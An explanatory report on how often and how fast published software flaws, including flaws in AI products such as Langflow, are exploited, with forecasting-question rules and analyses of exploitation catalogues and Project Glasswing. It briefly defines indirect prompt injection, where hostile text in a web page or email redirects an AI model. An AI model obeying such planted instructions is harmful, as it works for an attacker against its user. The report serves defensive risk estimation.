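# From published attack to documented victim: base rates for AI security exploits

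## What the base rate measures

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases. A doctor who knows that 1 patient in 200 with a certain cough has pneumonia starts from that figure before examining a patient. For attacks on AI systems, the past cases are attacks that researchers have publicly shown to work, and the outcome is a real victim. The estimate covers the fraction of published attacks that ever reach a victim and how long they take to do so. Most of the methods and vocabulary come from ordinary software security, which has kept dated records since the 1990s.

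### Flaws, exploits and techniques

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that someone can use to break its security. The CVE Program (2020), which runs the public numbering system for vulnerabilities, includes flaws in software, hardware, firmware and services. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. In a demonstration, also called a proof of concept, researchers run an exploit on their own systems, or on systems whose owners have agreed, and publish the result. A patch is a change to the product that removes the flaw.

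A CVE number is the public identifier of one disclosed flaw. A known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one, and others, including the security firm VulnCheck, keep their own. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that it has been exploited in the wild (on systems whose owners did not permit it), and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. A published demonstration does not meet the exploitation condition, and CISA does not require one for a listing.

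Zero-day exploitation happens before a flaw is publicly disclosed, and n-day exploitation happens after. Usage varies, and Breaker Rolfe (2024), writing for a trade site, counts exploitation as zero-day until a patch is released. If a vendor discloses a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the patch arrives on Friday, the attack is n-day exploitation by the disclosure rule and zero-day exploitation by the patch rule. The disclosure rule is more useful for studying the effects of publication.

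Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in content that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Like voice cloning, prompt injection is an attack technique that applies to many products, but each CVE number refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. A number and a patch are therefore possible for a flaw that makes one email assistant leak data when it reads a hostile message, but not for prompt injection in general. Under CISA's conditions, the technique can never enter the catalogue in its own right, however many people it harms.

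The period measured is also different for a technique. It starts when the technique is first demonstrated against any product and ends with the first victim on any product. A victim is therefore much more likely for a technique than for a single flaw. Suppose that 50 products are open to a technique and each has an independent 2% chance of producing a victim. The chance of at least one victim is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The real figure would be lower because the chances are linked, since products share components and attackers copy one another. Even so, a forecaster who applied the 2% for one flaw to the whole technique could underestimate the risk by a factor of ten or more.

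### The chain of dates

Several events usually occur between the demonstration of an attack and a database record, and published studies measure between different pairs of them, so their results can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, researchers find a flaw in a tool that companies use to build AI assistants, and a small clinic runs the tool on its own server.

| Event | Date | Days since the demonstration |
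|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a demonstration; the vendor releases a patch | 3 March 2025 | 0 |
| Someone posts a working exploit that needs little skill to run | 10 March | 7 |
| An attacker tries it on a patched server and fails | 14 March | 11 |
| An attacker breaks into the clinic's unpatched server and copies patient records | 2 April | 30 |
| The clinic's IT contractor detects the intrusion | 20 May | 78 |
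| The clinic publishes a notice to its patients | 14 July | 133 |
| A KEV catalogue lists the flaw | 4 August | 154 |

The lag from first public demonstration to first documented harm is 30 days. Nobody outside the clinic could have worked this out before 14 July, because the harm was not reported until then, 103 days after it happened. The catalogue listed the flaw 124 days after the harm, so an analyst who took the listing date for the date of the harm would put the lag at 154 days, about five times the correct figure. A listing can also come too early. CISA counts attempted exploitation, including attempts against honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers), so it could have listed this flaw after the failed attempt on 14 March, before there was any victim.

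We seldom have all seven dates for a real case. Langflow is an open-source platform for building AI applications. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026), Langflow's developers fixed a severe flaw in July 2026 and CISA added it to its catalogue on 5 August, but no details of the exploitation were available. Outsiders knew when the flaw was fixed and listed, but not when the first attempt occurred or when there was a first victim. The gap before a listing can also last years. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that dates from 2019 and entered the catalogue on 26 August 2026. The listing date doesn't show whether attackers started using the flaw that summer or years earlier.

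For this reason, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, treat an accurate catalogue date as the latest day on which exploitation could have begun. They also distinguish strictly between the publication of an exploit and its use, because they found that 40% of the supposed exploitation dates in their first measurement were dates on which somebody had published exploit code.

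### Where the model comes from

The practice of dividing a flaw's history into dated states owes most to *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which refined earlier, looser talk of phases into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting occurs when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. Death comes when too few vulnerable systems remain to matter, or when attackers lose interest.

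They then tested the model on incident records from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of computer intrusions. One of their cases was phf, a small directory program that shipped with two popular web servers. Jennifer Myers posted the details of a flaw in it to a public mailing list on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to fix it followed within weeks. The first known script for exploiting it appeared in June. Few intrusions were reported before then. Reports rose sharply only in August, six months after the disclosure, and continued until November 1998.

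So even a well-documented flaw has more than one lag. The first intrusions through phf came before the script and the wave came months later, so a forecaster has to know which of the two a question is about. Arbaugh and colleagues had expected intrusions to rise from a flaw's discovery until its patch, then fall. But in all three of their cases the patch was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and they concluded that scripting, more than disclosure, set off the widespread attacks.

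Their evidence has a limit that affects most later work too. They picked the three flaws with the most incidents in the files, so their data can show how exploitation unfolds over time but not how often a flaw is never exploited. They also pointed out that the files were incomplete, because most organisations prefer not to report a break-in and a competent intruder destroys the evidence of how it happened.

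Later models split the states more finely. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* divides scripting into two events, "exploit public" and "attacks observed", and assumes no causal link between them, since attackers can use exploits they never publish.

The events don't have to occur in the order the table lists them. Arbaugh and colleagues fixed the order of only birth, discovery and disclosure. In the autumn of 2026, attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that gives employees remote access to company networks, before the flaws were public. Researchers at the security firm Volexity discovered the attack and reported it to Ivanti (Help Net Security, *CISA to federal agencies*, 2026). No public demonstration preceded the attack, so there is no lag from demonstration to harm to measure, and the lag from disclosure to harm is negative. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy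 warn against averaging such cases with n-day cases. If one flaw is exploited ten days before disclosure and another ten days after, the average lag is zero, even though neither was exploited on the day of disclosure.

### Choosing the past cases

The set of past cases behind a base rate is its reference class. Every new case belongs to many reference classes. The flaw in the invented tool, for example, is a software flaw, a flaw with a published demonstration, a flaw in an internet-facing product, and a flaw in AI software. Attackers may have exploited a different fraction of the flaws in each class, and no rule determines which class is the right one.

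Narrow classes resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases. If attackers have exploited 2 of the 40 known flaws in some type of AI product, the rate is 5%. Evidence that they exploited one more of the 40 would raise it to 7.5%, and withdrawing one mistaken report would lower it to 2.5%. The same changes would hardly affect the rate for a class of 40,000 flaws, but most of those flaws might be in products that have little in common with the one in question. The usual compromise is to start from the broad class's rate and adjust towards the narrow class's rate as cases accumulate.

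The reference class also has to measure time from the same event as the question. Studies of ordinary software tend to start at disclosure because that date is nearly always on record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date the disclosure of 98% of the exploited flaws they examined, but a public exploit for only 36%. A lag measured from disclosure needs adjusting before it can be applied to a question about a demonstration that appeared three months after disclosure.

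### Share exploited and lag

If attackers exploit 2 of 100 flaws, both within a day of disclosure, it is misleading to say that flaws of this kind are "exploited within a day", because the typical lag of under a day describes only the two that were exploited. The chance that attackers will exploit the next such flaw within a day is 2%.

In general, the chance that attackers exploit a flaw within t days is

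P(t) = s × F(t)

where s is the share that attackers ever exploit and F(t) is the fraction of those exploited flaws that they reach within t days. In the example s is 0.02 and F(1) is 1. Statistics on "time to exploit" describe F alone.

In a slower hundred, by comparison, attackers eventually exploit 40 flaws, but only 4 in the first 30 days, so s is 0.4, F(30) is 0.1, and P(30) is 4%. Attackers exploit twice as many flaws in this group as in the fast hundred in the first month, and twenty times as many in the end, even though the slower group would look safer to anyone who considered only the typical lag. A flaw in the fast hundred that attackers have left alone for 30 days is out of danger, but attackers will still exploit 36 of the 96 untouched flaws in the slow hundred, or 37.5%.

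The contrast also appears in real data. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found that about 4% of CVE-numbered flaws had public exploit code within a year, but that among the flaws that ever got such code, the median wait was two days. These figures measure the publication of code, not its use in attacks. News coverage tends to report only the more alarming kind of figure. Breaker Rolfe opens with the finding that attackers used 70% of the exploited flaws of 2023 as zero-days and that the average time to exploit had fallen to five days. Both figures leave out every flaw that nobody exploited. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. That count is useful for measuring the volume of attacks, but it has no denominator, so it can't give the odds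 that any one flaw will be exploited.

### Who needs the estimate

Defenders need the base rate to decide what to patch first. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their patching by whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, contrasts this with treating all vulnerabilities equally. The order allows agencies to defer low-risk flaws, which is sensible only if attackers exploit a small share of them. For high-risk flaws, the more harmful error is to overestimate the lag before exploitation. CISA gave agencies two days to fix the Langflow flaw after listing it, and a team that had planned on a month would have left its servers open for about four weeks past that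 deadline.

An insurer sets a price for the whole year, so it matters less whether an attack arrives in March or May. The costly mistake is to underestimate the share of flaws that are exploited, especially for a product that many policyholders run, because one exploited flaw can then lead to hundreds of claims at once.

Regulators work even more slowly, and a rule can take years to write, so their most damaging mistake is probably to treat a lack of reported victims as proof that an attack is harmless, when victims exist but have not yet been reported. Regulating in response to every demonstrated attack also wastes companies' money and attention on attacks that nobody ever uses, but a regulator can withdraw a needless rule more easily than undo a harm.

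Forecasters are scored on dated questions, and being confident because of the wrong number hurts their scores most. Someone who reads that exploitation takes five days on average, and therefore puts 95% on a victim within the month, has ignored the share exploited and will usually score badly. Mistaking the end point can do just as much damage. If the question about the invented tool had asked for a public report of a victim by 30 June 2025, the correct answer would have been no, although by then an attacker had had the clinic's records for almost three months.

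## Deciding what counts as a demonstration and as a harm

A forecasting question is usable only if two people who check the answer separately reach the same result. A question about the lag from demonstration to harm therefore needs one rule for the start date and another for the end date. The forecaster has to set both rules before collecting past cases.

### When the clock starts

An attack technique has at least three possible start dates. Suppose that on 1 February 2023 someone publishes an essay describing a way to attack AI assistants that take notes in meetings. On 10 September 2023 researchers make the attack work against an assistant they built themselves, and on 20 May 2024 against a product with several million users. On 15 November 2024 a company loses data to it. The lag to the data loss is 653 days from the description, 432 from the first working demonstration and 179 from the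 first demonstration against a widely used product.

The description of an attack is the weakest starting point for a base rate. Nobody keeps a list of attacks that people described and never got to work, so the share exploited would have no denominator. Hindsight also pushes the start date earlier for attacks that have had victims, because people go back and find older texts that anticipated them. They rarely do this for attacks that came to nothing.

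A working demonstration is the best default because it is easier to date and check. Starting from a demonstration on a widely used product is closer to what attackers would face, but "widely used" then needs a number, such as a million users. It also excludes techniques that researchers never took that far. Those are probably less practical, so excluding them raises the share exploited. It helps to record all three dates for every past case and state which one the calculation uses.

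The starting date for a single flaw could be its disclosure, its first proof of concept or its first functional exploit. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) took the earliest date in any write-up it found as the disclosure date, because the US National Vulnerability Database listed only 26% of the 103,137 flaws studied on the day they were disclosed. It also separated proofs of concept, many of which only crash the target program, from functional exploits, which achieve the flaw's full effect. The first functional exploit is the more meaningful starting date, but the paper could date only 10% of the functional exploits it knew of, so a forecaster who requires that date will have to discard most past cases.

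The source of the date matters as much as its definition. Suciu and colleagues report that 71% of flaws had a proof of concept on the day of disclosure, presumably counting only flaws that ever got one, since just a fifth or so did. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, working with exploited flaws, found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public exploit. Much of the gap probably comes from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's sources. They included only exploits from the public archive Exploit-DB and from monitored online channels, so if an exploit appeared earlier on a researcher's blog, that date was not recorded.

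Some flaws are attacked before anyone demonstrates them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*, attackers exploited CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, about 20 hours after its disclosure. They worked from the text of the advisory, before any public exploit code existed. If a demonstration requires code, none preceded the attack, so there is no lag from demonstration to measure. But GCVE (2026), an initiative for publishing vulnerability data without a central authority, also accepts a reproducible technical description as a proof of concept in its draft format for recording observations. If the advisory was detailed enough to meet that test, it was itself the demonstration, and the lag from demonstration was also about 20 hours.

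### When the clock stops

Evidence of harm comes in degrees, and each rung of the ladder below requires more than the one before it.

| Rung | Evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious content seen | Someone finds hostile text, attack code or scanning traffic outside a research setting | That anyone attacked a particular system with it |
| 2. Attempt | A sensor, often a honeypot, records an attack | That the attack worked on a real owner's system |
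| 3. Confirmed compromise | Investigators trace a break-in on a real system to the flaw or technique | That the owner lost anything |
| 4. Measured loss | A public report identifies or counts the victims and states what they lost | That this was the earliest loss |

Malicious prompts that researchers find on web pages belong on the first rung. Documented harm, the fourth rung, requires an identifiable or countable victim and a loss of data, money, service or safety, though nobody has to put a monetary figure on the loss.

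GCVE (2026) makes similar distinctions in its draft format for KEV entries, which separates scanning, attempts, successful exploitation and confirmed compromise, and forbids treating one as another. Its list of signals doesn't include losses that follow a compromise, so forecasters need another source for those.

Even when the stages of an attack are written down, organisations use the same terms for different stages. When malicious code runs successfully on a honeypot, CISA calls the event attempted exploitation, because the attacker gets no information from a real target. GCVE allows the label "successful exploitation" for the same event if the honeypot was suitably instrumented, though never "confirmed compromise". A question that resolves on "successful exploitation" could therefore resolve yes or no on the same event, depending on which definition is used.

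The certainty of the evidence is separate from how far the attack got. Jericho (2024), in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, praises CISA's standard of proof as rigorous but objects that meeting it takes so long that the catalogue lags behind the mass exploitation of some flaws. CISA requires strong evidence that an attack took place but not that it succeeded, so "confirmed" on a KEV entry may mean only that attackers tried. GCVE records certainty separately by giving each piece of evidence a confidence score from 0 to 1 that applies only to the rung claimed. An analyst can therefore be almost sure that attackers tried a flaw without knowing whether they harmed anyone.

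The CVE-2026-33017 attacks are a good test of this. The security firm Sysdig recorded attacks on its own honeypots from six internet addresses over 48 hours, and thought the first four addresses probably belonged to one operator. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the firm on stolen keys and credentials, but attacks on honeypots don't show that a victim suffered a loss. On this evidence alone, the flaw belongs on the second rung.

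### One flaw, four answers

An earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, got as far as reported infections. Langflow's developers fixed it in March 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet* says the flaw became public in early April and the first proofs of concept appeared about a week later. CISA listed it on 5 May. In June the security firm Trend Micro reported that attackers had used a public proof of concept to infect exposed Langflow servers with Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

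A forecaster in mid-April 2025 might have had to say whether attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days of the first proof of concept. The answer depends on which rung counts as exploitation.

| Rung required | Earliest dated evidence | Time since the first proofs of concept | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content seen | 5 May 2025 at the latest | At most 3 to 4 weeks | Yes |
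| Attempt | 5 May 2025, CISA's listing | 3 to 4 weeks | Yes |
| Confirmed compromise | June 2025, Trend Micro's report | 6 to 12 weeks | Unproven, since the infections may predate the report |
| Measured loss | None established by these reports | Open | No, on this evidence |

Whoever writes the question also has to decide whether a hijacked machine counts as a loss. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* describes the Flodrix botnet as a tool mainly for flooding other people's systems with traffic. The owner of an infected server has lost control of it but may not have lost data, money or service, and the targets of the traffic may never learn that Langflow was involved.

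Several reports can rest on the same piece of evidence. The Hacker News and SecurityWeek both covered the botnet finding, but both credit it to Trend Micro, so it would not meet a rule requiring two independent sources.

Databases can move a case up the ladder without new evidence. GCVE's public database shows CISA's listing of this flaw as evidence of "successful exploitation" with 80% confidence, although CISA's criteria require only an attempt. The same record includes an entry from the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs honeypots. That entry has the status "confirmed" and a severity of 98, but its evidence consists of attempts. The 98 looks like the flaw's technical severity score of 9.8 multiplied by ten. GCVE's October 2026 draft prohibits this conversion because severity in a KEV entry is supposed to describe observed consequences.

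### What an exploitation date records

Most forecasters will take their end dates from catalogues, so they need to know what those dates mean. The most direct evidence is a November 2026 study by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. They gathered every identifier with evidence of exploitation on one installation of Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source tool that combines vulnerability records, vendors' advisories, KEV catalogues and individual sightings. Nearly all of the 3,758 identifiers were CVE numbers. For each one, the software picked the earliest dated evidence of exploitation and kept a link to its source record. Two identifiers had evidence only from after the cut-off of 3 November 2026, which left 3,756 dates.

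Of these, 2,401 (64%) are dates on which a KEV catalogue listed the flaw. Another 875 (23%) are first-hand observations, all but two of them from Shadowserver. A further 343 come from posts in online channels, classified by a language model whose error rate nobody has measured. The remaining 137 are other kinds of sightings, and 87 of those repeat a catalogue listing.

Even the first-hand dates are weak evidence of harm, because a honeypot detects only attempts against itself, and only from the day its operators start watching for a given flaw. The study therefore provides a good deal of information about when evidence of exploitation appeared, but very little about victims.

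Catalogues also add old flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, its catalogue's first day, and Shadowserver's history added 324 on 14 October 2023. CIRCL's installation imported 2,523 entries from the Previdian catalogue on 19 June 2026. Bulk additions like these account for 1,041 of the exploitation dates. Attackers had started exploiting the flaws earlier, often by years, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy left these dates out of their intervals.

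Their first run, on 28 October 2026, gave very different results. They could trace every date to its source, which let them find and correct four errors.

| Error | Correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One collector had recorded Exploit-DB entries, which are publications of exploit code, as exploitation | They reclassified 2,225 of the 5,620 dates | Identifiers fell to 3,574; those "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86; the median wait for a patch, where exploitation came first, fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days |
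| The software treated Shadowserver's first detections as mere listings | They marked the detections as observations and flagged backlog days | 949 dates became first-hand observations |
| Previdian had filled 375 listing dates with the time the CVE record appeared | They discarded those dates | Flaws "exploited before disclosure" numbered 69 instead of 157 |
| Copies republished by the Linux distributor SUSE had replaced about 3,600 Red Hat advisories | They restored the originals | 49 patch dates moved earlier and 12 new ones appeared |

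The arithmetic stayed the same throughout. Of the errors, the Exploit-DB one matters most for measuring the lag from demonstration to harm, because it counted demonstrations as attacks. With the uncorrected data, many flaws would have shown a lag of zero when there was only a demonstration. The final November run, which also included newer listings, put the median wait for a patch at 7.6 days, about a fifth of the first figure, based on only the 59 remaining flaws.

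In the study, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation was 298 days. The middle half of the 2,389 flaws took between about 28 days and 3.6 years. These figures cover only flaws whose first evidence came after disclosure and didn't fall on a backlog day. For another 69 flaws, the evidence came before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days.

This interval usually ends when a catalogue lists the flaw as exploited, so it isn't a reliable measure of how long attackers take. For example, CIRCL's *CVE-2025-34023 (GCVE-0-2025-34023)* concerns a flaw in an internet phone that became public on 6 October 2020. The catalogue entry gives 11 May 2026 both as the day someone first saw exploitation and as the day the catalogue asserted it, a lag of 2,043 days. The matching dates suggest that the maintainers entered the listing date because they had no better one.

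The true median wait for the first attack is therefore probably well below 298 days, although the data can't show how far below. The figure covers only exploited flaws and starts at disclosure, so it gives neither the share of flaws exploited nor the lag from a demonstration. It also depends on how a catalogue selects its entries. CISA, for instance, chooses them with US federal agencies in mind. The figure is most useful for questions that resolve when a catalogue lists a flaw, because it measures roughly the right event for flaws that eventually get listed. For those questions, a five-day average time to exploitation would be badly misleading.

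### A question that can be resolved

The invented AI tool from the previous section, which researchers attacked in a published demonstration on 3 March 2025, can serve as the subject of a complete question:

> Will an attacker use this flaw to cause documented harm to at least one victim on or before 30 August 2025, according to reports published on or before 28 November 2025?

| Element | Rule | Ambiguity it removes |
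|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 March 2025, when researchers published a working attack on the product. Earlier descriptions don't change the date. | Whether the clock starts at the idea, the disclosure or the demonstration |
| End | The day the victim first lost data, money, service or safety. If a report gives only a month, use its last day. | Whether the harm, its discovery or its announcement stops the clock |
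| Sources | The victim's own notice, a court or regulatory filing, or first-hand findings from the vendor, a government agency or a security firm. | Whether a catalogue listing or a news story repeating someone else's finding is enough |
| Threshold | One victim whom a source names or counts, with the loss traced to this flaw. Honeypots and consenting systems don't count. A hijacked server counts only if its owner also suffered one of the listed losses. | Whether attempts, decoys and botnet infections count |
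| Deadline | Harm within 180 days of the demonstration, and publication within 90 days after that. Later corrections don't change the answer. | What to do with late reports and edited records |

The separate deadline for publication leaves time for late reports. The clinic's case counts, with the theft on 2 April and the notice on 14 July. The failed attack of 14 March wouldn't have counted.

Whoever resolves the question can still use KEV catalogues to find a report, but the rules shouldn't accept a listing in place of one. GCVE (2026) opened a directory in September 2026 that initially listed the catalogues of CISA, CIRCL, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, Shadowserver and Previdian, and lets them make independent claims about the same flaw.

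If a question resolves on a listing, it needs a fixed date for reading the catalogue, because entries can change. The *KEV Change Log*, an hourly record of changes to the CISA, ENISA and CIRCL catalogues kept by the small site 0dayNews, shows 46 additions, two edits and two removals between 21 October and 24 November 2026. Under GCVE's rules, a removal means only that the publisher no longer stands behind the claim, so it doesn't prove that nobody exploited the flaw.

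Copying the criteria into the question is safer than writing "as CISA defines it", because CISA could revise the definition while the question is open. Smith reports that CISA's June 2026 order revoked the directive under which it wrote the criteria described here, though the agency has committed to keeping the catalogue current.

The rules also have to cover the absence of evidence. When a publisher declares that it knows of no exploitable flaw in a product, GCVE requires it to name the sources it consulted and when it stopped looking. A "no" here must likewise mean only that nobody found a qualifying report in the permitted sources by 28 November 2025. Some cases will still require judgement, such as whether an investigator has shown that this flaw, and not a stolen password, caused a loss. The question should specify in advance who will decide.

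## How many published software flaws are ever exploited

Going by the KEV catalogues, attackers exploit 1% to 2% of published flaws. Other estimates range from 0.1% to more than 10%, mainly because they use different sets of flaws as the denominator and accept different evidence of exploitation. The catalogues also include flaws that attackers only tried to exploit, so the share that ever cause documented harm is smaller.

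### New listings divided by new flaws

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, additions to the catalogue rose by 10%, to 495, while new CVEs rose by 45%, to about 35,000 if the 1.4% ratio is right.

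AI tools explain part of the growth in CVEs. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026. That is more than three times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

The numerator and denominator of the 1.4% count different flaws, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw published in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, breaks down the 495 exploited flaws by age. For 148 of them, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication, and for 55 it came more than four years after. None of the 148 can be among the CVEs published in early 2026. A flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 is in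 the denominator now but won't be counted as exploited until 2028.

These errors cancel out only while the number of new flaws stays constant. Suppose 20,000 flaws are published every six months and attackers eventually exploit 2% of them, half in the period they are published and half in the next. In each period, attackers then exploit 200 new flaws and 200 older ones, so the ratio is 400 to 20,000, or 2%. If the number of new flaws rises by 45%, to 29,000, attackers exploit 290 new flaws and 200 older ones in that period. The ratio drops to 1.7%, although attackers still eventually exploit 2% of the flaws.

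So some of the fall from 2.7% is arithmetic, but some looks real. Garrity also grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which they were published. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 had reached the catalogue within 31 days, against 196 and 194 for the 2024 and 2025 groups he compares. Because the total number of published flaws was much larger in 2026, a similar number of exploited flaws is a smaller share, at least for the first month. He warns that the newest groups are still incomplete.

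The ratio also depends on which products have CVE numbers. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to plugins for the website software WordPress, after three organisations began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Content management systems such as WordPress now make up a third of VulnCheck's additions, so the overall rate largely reflects software other than AI products. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026 but did not count the published flaws in those products, so the share exploited cannot be calculated from these figures.

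### Following the same flaws: Project Glasswing

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) avoids the problem by following each flaw from its publication. The paper studies Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, had access when Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so 267 Chinese firms serve as a comparison group that never had access. A second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms covers only the months to May 2026, because some of them may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

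Mosk used all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. He dated exploitation by the earliest evidence in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue and measured it within fixed windows of 30, 60 and 90 days from publication. He counted a flaw towards a window only if that window had ended by 28 October 2026, so he left flaws published in September 2026 out of the 90-day figure rather than counting them as not exploited.

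His figures for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 are the best available estimate of the share exploited.

| | Glasswing firms | 26 large non-Chinese firms | Chinese firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 9,246 | 5,287 | 3,906 | 84,790 |
| Exploited within 90 days | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Exploited by 28 October 2026 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
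| Number exploited by then | 221 | 75 | 63 | 1,265 |
| Median days from publication to first evidence | 0 | 6 | 175 | 17 |
| Share of exploited flaws that CISA lists | 72% | 52% | 6% | 16% |

Across the four groups, 1,624 of the 103,229 flaws had been exploited, or about 1.6%, though a flaw that affects two firms may be counted twice. The figure is a minimum because the flaws had been public for only seven to 34 months.

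The Chinese column shows how much the measured exploitation rate depends on who is watching for attacks. The share of flaws reported as exploited within 90 days is three times as high for Glasswing firms as for Chinese firms, but by October 2026 it is only one and a half times as high. Most of the exploited Chinese flaws are in routers and cameras, which botnets attack at scale, and half of them went at least 175 days before anyone reported exploitation. Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products are no rarer, but that observers notice them later.

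The choice of catalogue distorts the comparison even more than the choice of window. CISA focuses on US federal agencies, and its catalogue lists only about four of the 63 exploited Chinese flaws. Using that catalogue alone would put the share of flaws exploited at 1.7% for Glasswing firms and 0.1% for Chinese firms, a seventeenfold difference.

### More disclosures, the same number exploited

Mosk then compared the change in the Glasswing firms after April 2026 with the change in the other firms over the same months, to cancel out trends common to both. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose by even more, so the additions were not trivial bugs.

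After the launch, the whole Glasswing group published two thirds more flaws a month than the roughly 340 it had published before. The number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, so the share exploited fell from 1.9% to 1.1%.

In Mosk's regressions, the chance of exploitation within three months fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 1.9%, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The chance within one month fell by 0.9 points, from 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms. The one-month comparison with the non-Chinese firms and the three-month comparison with the Chinese firms also showed declines, but these were not statistically significant. Mosk calls the decline suggestive because the programme has only 13 firms. The three-month comparison with the Chinese firms rests on especially few exploited flaws, with eight on the Chinese side and 59 on the Glasswing side.

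A lower exploited share doesn't show that Glasswing prevented any attacks. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody is already using it, but a code scan can find a flaw before anyone exploits it. Adding a large batch of scanned flaws lowers the exploited share even if attackers behave exactly as before. Prevention would reduce the number of zero-days, which did not change. Mosk expects any such effect to take longer, since attackers had largely developed the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch.

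He also cautions that some of the evidence of exploitation comes from the Glasswing firms' own security teams, that the fixed windows end at three months, and that the data exclude flaws the firms had found but not disclosed. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity findings in the first month, most of them still undisclosed.

### Flaws that AI systems found

If AI tools find a different sort of flaw, the general rate may not apply to their discoveries. Garrity combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a database from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%.

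Garrity compares this 1.3% with the overall 1.4% and sees no sign that AI-discovered flaws are inherently more likely to be exploited. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is loose, because 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws and 1.4% is a ratio of two flows. Mosk's 90-day shares of 0.6% to 1.8% are a better match if most of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, as seems likely. With only fourteen cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the true rate could be somewhat above or below the general one. The share can also only rise as the flaws age.

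For Anthropic's findings alone, the exploitation rate depends heavily on the denominator. The company reported 23,019 findings, of which Garrity could trace 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. That is a rate of 0.8%, with an interval from roughly 0.1% to 4%. Dividing by all 23,019 findings instead gives 0.004%, which is almost useless as a measure of danger because most of the findings were not public and attackers had no chance to respond to them.

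### Flaws with public exploit code

All the rates so far include flaws that nobody has demonstrated. A forecaster who starts from a published demonstration needs to know what share of flaws with exploit code are exploited. That share should be higher, because exploit code makes an attack easier and because people write it for flaws that matter.

In a press release on its 2025 data, VulnCheck (2026) counted 10,480 CVEs with 2025 identifiers that had exploit code. It added 884 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year, and 47.7% of them, about 422, had 2025 identifiers. If all 422 were among the 10,480, attackers had exploited 4.0% of the flaws with exploit code.

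That figure is an upper limit because some of the 422 flaws probably had no published exploit. VulnCheck found no public or commercial exploit for about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks. If the same proportion held for the 422, about 281 would remain and the share would drop to 2.7%.

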